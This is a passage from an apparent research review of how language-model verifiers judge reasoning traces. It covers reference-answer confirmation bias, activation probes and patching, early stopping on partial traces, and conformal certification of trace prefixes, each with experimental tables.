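Another example is more debatable. In the problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. A solution labeled circular uses a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to assert that he has 20 trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave the solution a 3 and credited it with the equation t + 2t = 60, which it doesn't contain. But the solution does include a correct check, in inflated language, that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles, so the grade is easier to defend than it would be if the solution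 were purely circular.

The classification is also rough. On 100 checks that people also labelled, Haiku's labels matched theirs 73% of the time for the method and 75% for how the verifier handled the flaw. For the closed models, Haiku had only summaries of the reasoning to classify.

For more direct evidence, the team recorded the activations of four open models at the last word of the solution, before each model began its check. For each model, they trained a probe on these activations to predict whether the reasoning was valid, using cases where the model's own verdict was right. In GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on new cases of this kind, but below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had wrongly accepted.

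Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of validity. A simpler explanation fits the result equally well. In the training cases, the model's verdict always matches the solution's validity, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict, in which case it would fail exactly when the verdict is wrong. The results from further probes, applied at ten points during the check, can be explained the same way. For invalid solutions that the model accepted, the estimated probability of validity started near 50% and climbed above 80% just before the verdict, as it would if the probes were tracking a verdict that was still forming.

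A probe trained on all the cases, including those the model got wrong, gives clearer evidence. GPT-oss-20B rejected 22.8% of the shuffled solutions, while the probe identified 84.0% of them. The activations therefore contained information about the shuffling that the verifier didn't use, as in the steering experiments by Zhou and colleagues. For missing premises, the probe did no better than the model's own verdicts.

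The last experiment in the study, called patching, keeps the reasoning fixed. It works as follows.

1. The team takes a flawed solution that the model accepted and adds 1 to its final answer, so that 25 becomes 26.
2. The model reads the altered solution, and the team saves its activations at the position of the answer.
3. The model reads the original solution again, and the team replaces its activations at that position with the saved ones.
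4. The model writes its check and gives a verdict.

The text is unchanged, but the model processes the answer as if it were the wrong number. The table shows how often the verdict changed from "correct" to "incorrect".

| Model | Wrong number written in the text | Activations replaced in all layers | Activations replaced in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
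| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The answer therefore causally affects the verdict, by about the same amount for every kind of flaw. But a careful verifier should also reject a solution with a wrong answer, so a changed verdict doesn't show that the model has detected the flaw. In one example, the patched model rejected an algebra solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, without mentioning the empty argument that produced it. The team counts this as a "strict rejection", the category for checks that identify the flaw, so the rise in strict rejections after patching is weak evidence that a right answer had kept the model from detecting the flaws.

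### From no answer to a certified one

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied errors that models made on their own. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered steps to answer 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Physicists marked the first false step in most of the 237 traces, and two models debated which step it was in all of them. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

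| Traces | Final answer | False step? |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | Right | No |
| 83 | Wrong | Yes |
| 24 | Right | Yes |

Eight models acted as verifiers and had to report whether a trace contained an error and, if so, the first wrong step. Four conditions varied the information they received about the answer. In the first, they saw no reference answer. In the second, they saw the correct answer with a warning that it was unverified and might be wrong. In the third, the prompt described the answer as "known correct" and added that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step. In the fourth, they gave a verdict without the answer, then saw the answer certified as correct and could revise their verdict. The table shows averages over the eight models.

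| Reference answer | Balanced accuracy | First errors located |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 26.1% |
| Unverified | 71.2% | 29.1% |
| Certified | 79.6% | 37.9% |
| Certified after a first verdict | 78.3% | 41.8% |

Giving verifiers a certified answer raised their balanced accuracy by 16 percentage points. They missed fewer flawed traces and wrongly flagged fewer sound ones. But the gain in detecting errors came entirely from traces with wrong answers, where the average detection rate rose by 29.9 points. On the 24 flawed traces with right answers, it fell by 8.3 points, from about 52% to 44%. With so few traces, that drop could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −19.6 to +3.0), but there is no sign of an improvement. For the average verifier, certification added about 25 correct flags on traces with wrong answers and removed two on flawed traces with right answers.

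Many of the flawed traces can be caught without using the reasoning, by a rule that flags a trace if its final answer differs from the certified one and accepts it otherwise. This rule flags all 83 traces with wrong answers, misses the 24 flawed traces with right answers, and raises no false alarms.

balanced accuracy = ½ × (83/107 + 130/130) = ½ × (77.6% + 100%) = 88.8%

This is nine points higher than the verifiers' average with a certified answer. It is also higher than the 84.4% scored by Claude Fable 5, the best verifier without a reference answer. The rule does well because 78% of the flawed traces have wrong answers and no clean trace does. A verifier that checks no reasoning can therefore score high on a benchmark with this mix.

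Among the traces with right answers, where comparing answers does not help, balanced accuracy rose only from 58.6% to 59.7%. Certification mainly made the verifiers more lenient toward these traces, so they raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer errors.

The revisions show the same pattern. After seeing the certified answer, the verifiers flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had previously accepted, but only 18.0% of the flawed right-answer traces. They also withdrew some correct flags.

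Verifiers given a certified answer were better at naming the first false step, but they also flagged a step after the true first error in more of the flawed traces (34.7%, up from 20.9%). They may have worked backwards from a wrong conclusion and stopped at the first problem they met, although the experiment can't confirm this.

In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a related gap on 2,530 solutions to university-level science and engineering problems. Their verifiers judged the answer and the derivation separately, and a solution passed only if both did. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about the answer 88.1% of the time and about the whole solution 77.0% of the time. With extended reasoning, the figures were 91.8% and 86.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 90.2% and 88.1% for GPT-5. Extended reasoning therefore seems to narrow the gap, at least when the prompt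 requires a separate verdict on the derivation.

### Certifying a wrong answer

The ladder of conditions compares right-answer traces with wrong-answer traces, which may differ in more than their answers. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that held each trace fixed and changed only the certified answer. They used seven of the eight verifiers and made two kinds of swap.

In 82 of the traces with wrong answers, they certified the trace's own wrong answer as correct. Each trace kept its false step, but its conclusion now matched the certified answer. The share of traces that verifiers flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when the true answer was certified. It was also 38.9 points lower than with no reference answer, so the false certificate itself made verifiers less likely to flag a trace.

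In 50 of the clean traces, the team kept the reasoning but replaced the answer with a wrong one that another generator had given to the same question. The share of traces flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy with no answer | Flawed traces: own wrong answer certified, compared with true answer | Flawed traces: own wrong answer certified, compared with no answer | Clean traces: false answer certified, compared with true answer |
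|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.5% | −19.5 | −18.3 | +20.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.8% | −56.1 | −23.2 | +45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.0% | −74.4 | −24.4 | +72.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.5% | −81.5 | −58.5 | +66.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 63.2% | −79.3 | −26.8 | +72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.5% | −72.0 | −57.3 | +63.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.4% | −78.7 | −64.1 | +65.8 |

The last three columns give changes in the share of traces flagged, in percentage points. Better verifiers were no less vulnerable to a false reference answer. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the flawed traces without a reference answer and 19.2% when given the matching false answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate changed least, but only because it flagged nearly every trace.

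Verifiers also accepted traces whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a verifier had correctly identified the step with the error when given no reference answer. Verifiers accepted only two of these traces when the prompt certified the true answer, but 98 (55%) when it certified the trace's own wrong answer. This is the most direct evidence of answer confirmation bias in either study, because the verifiers had already found the errors and only the certified answer changed.

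On clean traces, a conflicting certificate produced 199 new flags, and in 165 of them the verifier marked a step before the conclusion as wrong. The output format may explain part of this, because the prompt requires a step number and the trace must contain an error if the certificate is right. Even so, a user would receive a specific objection to a step that the experts considered sound.

False certificates can also arise by accident. The team closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They corrected the answers or removed the questions, but a less careful evaluation would have certified the wrong answers.

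### Supplying a whole solution

A reference solution gives the verifier steps to compare with those in the trace, as well as an answer. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether this helps. They asked six models to find the first wrong step in 1,002 incorrect student solutions to school problems and 2,077 incorrect solutions to competition problems. In the first condition, the model saw only the problem and the incorrect solution. In the second, it also saw a correct solution from the dataset. In the third, it first used the correct solution to rewrite the student's work with as few changes as possible, then compared the two versions.

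| Model, school problems | Problems solved | Error located, no solution | Error located, reference solution | Error located, corrected student solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 92.2% | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 83.9% | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 83.1% | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% |

Choosing a step at random would have been right 18.3% of the time. A reference solution helped five of the six models, but even the best missed the correct step in more than a third of cases. On the competition problems, no model in any condition located the correct step more than 51.1% of the time. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

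A reference solution may take a different route from the student's. It may have three steps where the student has six, with few matching intermediate results. Rewriting the student's work removes this mismatch, which probably explains why it helped most models. A model's ability to solve the problem was only weakly related to whether it located the error.

When Qwen2.5-72B-Math rewrote a student's work, it often left the first error in place and added more false steps later so that the result matched the reference answer. In one example, the model could solve the same step correctly on its own. The faulty rewrite then misled the model when it searched for the error.

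A wrong reference solution can make a model's verdicts less accurate than having no reference at all. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows how many of the 100 verdicts were right.

| Model | Its own solution as reference | Correct reference | Incorrect reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 88 | 91 | 60 |
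| Gemma3-27B | 86 | 93 | 51 |
| An unnamed frontier model | 91 | 92 | 81 |

Gemma did no better than guessing when the reference was incorrect. The frontier model was much better at resisting an incorrect reference, unlike the strong verifiers in the physics experiment. However, the references in *Cliff* included reasoning, where a capable model can find mistakes, while the physics prompts gave only an answer and a guarantee that it was correct.

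Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of problem in an earlier study of physics marking, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. Models given deliberately false solutions awarded some correct student answers almost no marks. For several models combined, the correlation with human marks was 0.885 with a correct solution and 0.772 with a false one. The models still ranked the students' answers fairly well, but their marks shifted toward the false solution.

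### When trusting the answer is reasonable

A verifier that relies on a certified answer isn't necessarily making a mistake. In the physics set, 107 of the 237 traces contain a false step, or 45%. Among the 154 with right answers, only 24 do, or 16%. Learning that an answer is right should therefore make a verifier less suspicious. If its evidence against a trace is equally strong for both kinds of flawed trace, the odds of an error should change as follows:

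new odds = old odds × 24/107

Suppose a verifier assigns a 50% probability to an error in a trace. Certifying that the answer is right should lower that probability to 18%. If the verifier starts at 95%, the probability should fall only to 81%. Certification should therefore remove uncertain flags and leave confident ones. This may explain much of the extra leniency toward right answers, since most of the verifiers performed poorly without a reference.

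The calculation doesn't justify dropping an error that the verifier can demonstrate. A false equation is still false when the final answer is right, and the prompt included a warning about this. But Yeadon and colleagues report only whether the verifiers kept a correct flag, not how confident they were in it, so some of the 98 dropped flags may have been low-confidence guesses that happened to name the right step.

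In factual question answering, judges can have the opposite problem and trust a supplied answer too little. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told judges to grade answers against a reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. A judge following the instruction should accept answers that match the new reference. On one set of science questions, random replacements cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the reference but contradicted its own knowledge. The drop nearly vanished when the false reference agreed with the judge's own belief. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

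These results are consistent if a verifier compares a trace with whichever answer it gives the most weight. On easy mathematics, that is its own answer. On familiar facts, it may be the answer the model learned in training, even when the reference differs. On hard physics, where a verifier often has no confident answer of its own, it can be a certified answer. The instructions also matter. GPT-5 followed a false reference because its task was to grade against that reference, while the physics verifiers' task was to look for false steps.

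### Whether an omission is an error

The two main studies define a flaw differently. Sun and colleagues count a missing step as invalid reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues count only false statements, so under their rules an omitted derivation is acceptable if what follows is true. The solution to Henry's bike trip contains no false statement and would pass under those rules, as would most shuffled solutions, whose calculations are all correct. Missing and shuffled steps make up 487 of the 1,001 flawed solutions in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, and the models accepted these types most often.

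The models accepted shuffled steps even though the grading prompt includes an example in which a solution in the wrong order gets only 1 out of 3. GPT-5.4 described one scrambled solution as "not ideal" but gave it full marks. The prompt has no example of a missing step. It mentions "logical leaps" among the reasons for a low grade, but graders have to decide how large a leap must be to count, which may be why people also did badly on missing steps.

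Other experiments on omissions have the same ambiguity. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted a required step from worked solutions and asked four small and mid-sized models whether the answer followed. They accepted 78% to 99% of these solutions. Madiraju notes that accepting them is defensible if a reader can infer the missing step from the rest. The largest model flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact, compared with 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 2.0% of intact ones.

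The standard is stricter in formal logic. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a derivation that concludes a device is "controlled" because it is operational and has dispensers, without citing the rule that connects these facts. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule. This is a false acceptance if the proof must be complete on its own, though many teachers would accept the same step in a student's homework.

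The physics study avoids this problem, but the errors it examined were mostly minor. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 errors in traces with right answers by their role in the argument.

| Role of the false step | Traces | Detected with no answer | Detected with certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an abandoned approach, or repaired later | 8 | 45.3% | 35.9% |
| In a side remark | 7 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
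| A slip that didn't change the result | 7 | 57.1% | 55.4% |
| Undermined the argument | 2 | 87.5% | 56.2% |

Only two of the 24 errors undermined the argument for the answer. One was in a trace about a violin with a mute on its bridge, where part of the question was whether a particular resonance frequency would rise or fall. The model correctly answered that it would fall, but argued from a decrease in amplitude when the actual reason is that the mute adds mass. The verifiers usually caught these two errors without a reference answer and less often with one, but two traces are far too few to support a conclusion.

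The standard also determines how common the problem appears. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that 17% of a sample of model responses reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. In the physics set, the figure is 10% if any false step counts and under 1% if the step must undermine the argument. The questions and models differed, so the 17% isn't directly comparable with the physics figures.

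A better test of answer confirmation bias would use many traces that reach the right answer through a false step. In the first section's pens problem, "4 × 3 = 14; 20 − 14 = 8" does this because its two mistakes cancel. Each verifier would judge the trace three times, with no reference answer, with 8 given as the correct answer, and with 6 given as the correct answer, and would have to identify any false steps. If it identifies 4 × 3 = 14 less often when given 8 than when given no reference answer, the matching answer has weakened its check of the reasoning.

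## Judging a trace before it is finished

A partial trace, or prefix, is the part of a trace before some cut. Developers cut traces short to save computation. A system can stop a generator once it has reasoned enough, or run several attempts in parallel and drop the weak ones. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, removed up to 90% of tokens by dropping attempts. A verifier that reads one step at a time can look for the first error, and a monitor must judge a prefix to intervene before an agent acts. Researchers can cut off the ending to test whether a verdict depends on the steps or on the final answer.

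### Four questions about a prefix

A user might want to know whether the steps so far are valid, whether the answer the prefix currently gives is right, whether the prefix contains enough to answer the problem, or whether the generator will succeed if it continues. The pens problem from the first section, where the right answer is 8, shows how these questions can have different answers.

| Prefix | Steps valid so far? | Current answer right? | Enough to answer from? | Will it succeed if continued? |
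|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12." | Yes | None yet | Yes | Very probably |
| "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 14." | No | None yet | Probably not | Only if the generator notices the mistake |
| "4 × 3 = 14. 20 − 14 = 8. So 8. Let me check." | No | Yes | Yes | Probably, but the check could turn 8 into 6 |
| "I need to find Mara's change." | Yes | None yet | Depends on who answers | Very probably |

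*Verify to Amplify* (2026) gives a formal version of the validity question. The verifier sees a prefix with a promise that every step before the last is correct, and decides whether the last step is correct too. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) turns such judgements into a score for a whole trace by multiplying them:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here p_t is the probability that step t is correct, given that all the earlier steps are. Multiplying these probabilities for ten steps at 0.97 each gives a score of 0.74. This score cannot rise as the trace gets longer, but the chance of eventual success can rise, for example when the generator corrects an earlier claim that 4 × 3 = 14. Predicting when a trace will stop, or whether its answer has stopped changing, is a different task.

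### Labelling a prefix by continuing it

Human labels for individual steps settle whether a prefix is valid wherever the cut falls. Whether its continuation will succeed is a matter of probability:

V(prefix) = P(final answer is correct | problem, prefix)

V depends on the generator and its sampling settings, since a strong model may correct an error in the prefix that a weak one can't. To estimate V, researchers sample many continuations and calculate the fraction that reach the right answer. Suppose a generator continues "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 14" fifty times. In 12 continuations it corrects the mistake and gives the right answer, 8, and in the other 38 it answers 6. The estimate is 12/50 = 0.24, with a 95% interval from about 0.14 to 0.37.

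A single continuation would have labeled this prefix either 1 or 0. Even a verifier that had the exact value of V and always predicted failure would be marked wrong on 24% of such prefixes. Single labels are even worse for comparing prefixes. If another prefix has a V of 0.45, one continuation of each would rank them correctly 34% of the time, rank them in the wrong order 13% of the time, and otherwise tie.

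Single labels can still be useful for training, because much of the noise averages out over many problems. It averages out less when all the prefixes of a trace take their labels from the same ending. Zhuang and colleagues accept this because resampling is expensive: fifty continuations at each of ten cuts would mean 500 generations per trace. Their training target starts at 0.5 and moves in a straight line toward the final outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

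target = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) × t/T

Here t is the position of the cut and T is the length of the trace. If the pens trace happens to recover and end in 8, a cut halfway through gets a target of 0.75, even if only 24% of continuations from that point would succeed.

Even a precise estimate of V doesn't measure validity. The automatic step labels described in the first section are estimates of V, so they don't measure validity either.

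### Forcing an answer at the cut

A method that takes less compute is to cut the trace off, add a cue such as "Final answer:", and have the generator answer immediately. The result indicates whether the partial trace was enough to answer from. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that over 90% of originally correct solutions stayed correct when models had to answer after the first 75% of their reasoning, and roughly three-quarters stayed correct when they had to answer after the first half. Cutting the trace also turned some wrong solutions into right ones, so further reasoning can sometimes lead a model from a right answer to a wrong one.

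A forced answer may be a lucky guess. In *Intra-Request Branch Orchestration for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Jiang, Shahout and colleagues (2025) force an answer every 16 tokens and label a cut as positive only if that answer and the next two are all correct. Each forced answer takes about ten tokens, far fewer than a full continuation.

The model can also answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the reasoning in the prefix. It may be able to answer from the question alone, so *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) includes a question-only condition and counts both the wrong answers that a prefix corrects and the right answers that it makes wrong. The prefix may also state the answer, leaving the model only to copy it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) therefore tracks how often the right answer has appeared by each point where the trace is cut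 off.

Interrupting a model can itself cause errors. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) interrupted Llama-3.1-8B and made it answer in two or three words. Even with 99% of the trace written, the forced answer matched the answer from the full trace on only 57 of 100 olympiad problems, compared with 88 of 100 school problems. A wrong forced answer is therefore weak evidence that the full trace would have failed.

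### Asking whether the reasoning suffices

The simplest prompted method puts the sufficiency question directly to a verifier. Jiang, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *FlashThink*, used a prompt that amounts to this:

> Here are a question and the thought so far. Is the thought sufficient for solving the question? Reply only yes or no.

The generator reasons until it writes a delimiter from a preset list. The verifier, a small model (Qwen2.5-7B), then reads everything written so far. If it outputs "yes", the generator stops reasoning and writes its answer. The table shows average scores over four benchmarks.

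| Generator | Score with full reasoning | Score with early stopping | Reasoning tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 77.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.6 | 83.9 | 77.5% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 80.7 | 79.7 | 70.1% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 79.5 | 79.7 | 61.8% |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 53.5%, or about 16 fewer correct answers. Small gains on the other three benchmarks offset most of this drop in the model's average. The other generators lost at most 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond.

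In several examples, the verifier replied "yes" before the generator had made any real progress on the problem. One problem asks for the greatest integer x that satisfies 6 − x > −9. DeepSeek-R1 had only restated the problem and written that it needed to solve for x when the verifier replied "yes". In a question about two astronauts moving near the speed of light, the verifier stopped the reasoning after the generator wrote that their velocities don't add classically. The generator then did the whole calculation in its answer, which isn't counted as reasoning. Its full output still shrank from 1,972 tokens to 639. However, the table counts only the savings in reasoning, so it overstates the total saving.

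Those "yes" verdicts were literally wrong, because the thoughts contained no solution, but they were right as predictions that the generator would solve the problem from there. The verifier may have been judging the difficulty of the question rather than the quality of the reasoning. The main comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include a version that stops the generator immediately. With larger Qwen2.5 verifiers on grade-school problems, the accuracy loss and the savings both shrank, as they would if the larger models were simply stricter about saying "yes".

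Jiang and colleagues also trained verifiers for this task, using labels from forced answers. They labeled a prefix sufficient if its forced answer was right, or if both that answer and the full trace's answer were wrong. This makes sense for saving tokens, but a "yes" means only that stopping there doesn't make the answer worse. With a trained verifier, QwQ-32B's accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 58.1% to 62.7%. However, the training questions came from the GPQA Main and Extended sets, which contain the Diamond questions, so the gain may not carry over to new questions.

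### Judging one step at a time

A verifier can also check a trace for errors before it is finished. In one condition of the physics study described in the previous section, Yeadon and colleagues showed eight verifiers the problem and the solution only up to the current step, with no reference answer. The verifiers were prompted to assume that someone had already checked the earlier steps and to decide whether the current one introduced the first error. A trace counted as flagged if the verifier flagged any of its steps.

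| Average over eight verifiers | Whole trace | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 61.4% |
| First errors located | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| Faulty traces missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |

As with any check of separate steps, false alarms accumulate with length. With independent mistakes, a verifier that wrongly flags a share f of sound steps will flag a correct trace of n steps with probability

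1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged about 82% of the clean traces in this condition, and Claude Fable 5 flagged 3.3%. For a ten-step trace, those rates correspond to an f of about 16% and 0.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash would therefore interrupt most clean traces, and it located the first error in only 28% of the faulty ones.

Average balanced accuracy fell when verifiers judged one step at a time, almost entirely because they missed more errors, not because false alarms accumulated. Based on the published averages, they accepted about 65% of clean traces in both conditions. Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted more of them one step at a time (17.8%) than when it saw the whole trace (7.8%). One likely reason for the missed errors is that an error is often easier to notice once it has produced an absurd result. By then, a verifier told to judge only the current step can't go back and flag the earlier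 one, as it could if it saw the whole trace.

Yeadon and colleagues note that accuracy was lowest when verifiers saw no conclusion, higher when they saw the trace's own conclusion, and highest when they saw a certified answer. This would fit verifiers relying on how a trace ends. But the no-conclusion condition also splits the trace and asks for many verdicts instead of one, so the researchers don't treat the gap as a measure of how much hiding the conclusion lowers accuracy. This format doesn't always hurt performance, since Fang and colleagues got gains from it on ProcessBench.

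Judging every prefix separately takes a lot of compute. *Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (2026) describes packing the prefixes of one output into a single prompt to reduce this. A mask keeps the verdict on each prefix from using any text after that prefix ends, so the model can judge all the prefixes in one pass.

### Accuracy by fraction shown

Few studies directly test prompted verifiers at several cut points. The closest published measurements come from trained classifiers, which are either text classifiers run on the prefix or probes of the generator's activations.

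Afzal and colleagues compared the two on mathematics problems. They trained each classifier on 10,000 examples to predict whether the finished trace would be correct, then tested it on 1,000 more, half of which ended up correct. The text classifier was BERT, a small language model from 2018. The table shows accuracy at five points in the trace, where 0% means the classifier saw only the question. Guessing would score 50%.

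| Generator and problems | Classifier | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, olympiad | Text | 69.1 | 67.9 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, olympiad | Probe | 76.4 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school | Text | 66.2 | 57.8 | 64.3 | 61.1 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school | Probe | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, algebra | Text | 53.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 51.7 | 50.6 |
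| Llama-3.1-8B, algebra | Probe | 60.0 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Mistral-7B, algebra | Text | 60.1 | 57.8 | 63.7 | 68.1 | 71.8 |
| Mistral-7B, algebra | Probe | 64.7 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 |

The probe usually did better than the text classifier, though the text classifier was ahead at a few cuts on the algebra problems. On the olympiad and school problems, both classifiers did about as well from the question alone as from the complete trace, so they were probably predicting from the difficulty of the question. The text classifier's improvement on Mistral's algebra traces may simply come from the wording of the wrong ones. These were multiple-choice problems, and when Mistral went wrong it often wrote that none of the options fitted.

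BERT can't do the algebra in these traces, and it reads at most 512 tokens, so it may not have seen the end of the longest ones. Its poor results don't show that a capable verifier would fail on the same text. The same objection applies to *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random success above a random failure. A probe of the activations reached 0.787 after the first step, and a text classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.590. The paper treats the gap as information that is in the activations but not in the text. But a classifier can't use word frequencies to check a calculation such as 4 × 3 = 14, so the text may contain information that it missed.

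A probe that predicts success early in a trace may mostly be detecting how difficult the problem is. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) had Qwen3-8B attempt 750 easy and 750 hard problems from the MATH dataset. After only four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. But the model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so predicting success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would be right 76.5% of the time, with an AUC of 0.77. The probe's AUC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it detected more than the split between easy and hard, but this could still include finer differences in difficulty.

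David also warns about comparing cuts at different lengths. All 1,500 traces had at least four tokens, but only 566 reached 512 tokens, and most of those were attempts at hard problems. If accuracy falls at later cuts, that may be because the easy problems have dropped out rather than because the signal has weakened. A fair comparison uses the same traces at every cut. Cutting at a percentage of the length, as Afzal and colleagues did, keeps every trace in the sample, but a live verifier can't do this because the final length isn't known while the trace is still being written.

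Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether a probe can predict if the answer reached so far in a trace is correct. They split long traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", extracted the answer from each part, and trained the probe on the model's activations at the end of each part. For an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, the probe's AUC was 0.84. Its probabilities were also well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers it rated at 0.8 were right.

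The team then stopped the model at the first answer that the probe rated above a threshold.

| Stopping rule | Final answers right | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 88.6% | None |
| Stop above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

Stopping at a probe threshold of 0.80 gave 87.4% accuracy, while stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% for a similar amount of compute. The probe therefore detected more than the tendency of later answers to be better.

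The probe was less accurate before the model had written its answer. Its accuracy peaked at 79%, and was 14 points lower when it saw only the first 10% of the text leading up to an answer, 10 points lower at the halfway point and 5 points lower at 95%. About 77% of the answers in this set were right, so always predicting "right" would have been almost as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUC is better evidence that the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe transferred poorly from mathematics to logic puzzles, where one trained on grade-school problems had an AUC of only 0.56.

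None of these experiments gave the same prefixes to a capable prompted verifier. A direct test would give it traces cut at several points, including one that shows only the question, and compare its verdicts with resampled estimates of V. If the verifier did no better at later cuts than from the question alone, it would be judging the problem rather than the reasoning.

### Certifying a prefix

When a trace goes wrong late, a user may want to keep the steps before the error. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that limits how often the kept steps contain an error. It works with any method that gives each step a risk score. The procedure keeps steps from the start until one scores above a threshold, then discards that step and everything after it.

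In one example, James has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14, but the trace omits the loss and calculates the new total as 90 + 14 = 104. That step's risk score is 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so the procedure keeps only the two steps before it. The later steps that use the wrong total have scores below 0.05, which is why the procedure doesn't keep every low-scoring step.

To set the threshold, the team uses n calibration traces with labelled steps. For each possible threshold, they count how many of these traces would keep at least one wrong step. They then choose the highest threshold that satisfies

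(1 + number of traces that keep a wrong step) / (n + 1) ≤ α

α is the error rate the user will tolerate. With 199 calibration traces and an α of 5%, at most nine of the prefixes kept from those traces may contain a labelled error. The probability that the prefix kept from a new trace contains one is then at most 5%.

This guarantee holds even when the risk scores are poor, though the procedure then satisfies it by keeping very little. It requires the calibration traces and the new trace to be exchangeable, which they are if they are random draws from the same source. A new generator, a different prompt or harder problems can break that assumption.

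The 5% limit also applies to an average over all traces, including those with no errors. If 20% of traces contain an error, the procedure could keep a wrong step in a quarter of those traces and still meet the limit. Cheung and colleagues left out one dataset in which only 1.8% of traces contained an error, because the procedure met the limit by keeping every trace whole. The guarantee also covers only errors that the labels record. The method works on finished traces, so it can't be used to decide when to stop a generator.

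With trained step scorers and an α of 5%, the procedure kept 97.2% of steps on arithmetic problems and 81.6% on grade-school word problems. A version that kept or rejected each trace whole kept 95.8% and 77.9%. Four models then completed the kept prefixes. In five of eight combinations of model and dataset, this produced more right answers than the best alternative, which could be the question alone, the full trace or the keep-or-reject version. The largest gain was 5.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse on both datasets, possibly because a Llama model had written the original traces and Llama-3.1-8B tended to repeat their wrong answers.

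The procedure's stopping point mattered much more than these averages suggest. Among traces with a wrong answer and a labelled error, models scored 20.3 points higher when given a prefix that ended just before the first error than when given the full trace. When the prefix included the error, they scored 20.1 points lower than when given only the question.

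## Whether a settled-looking trace is taken for a correct one

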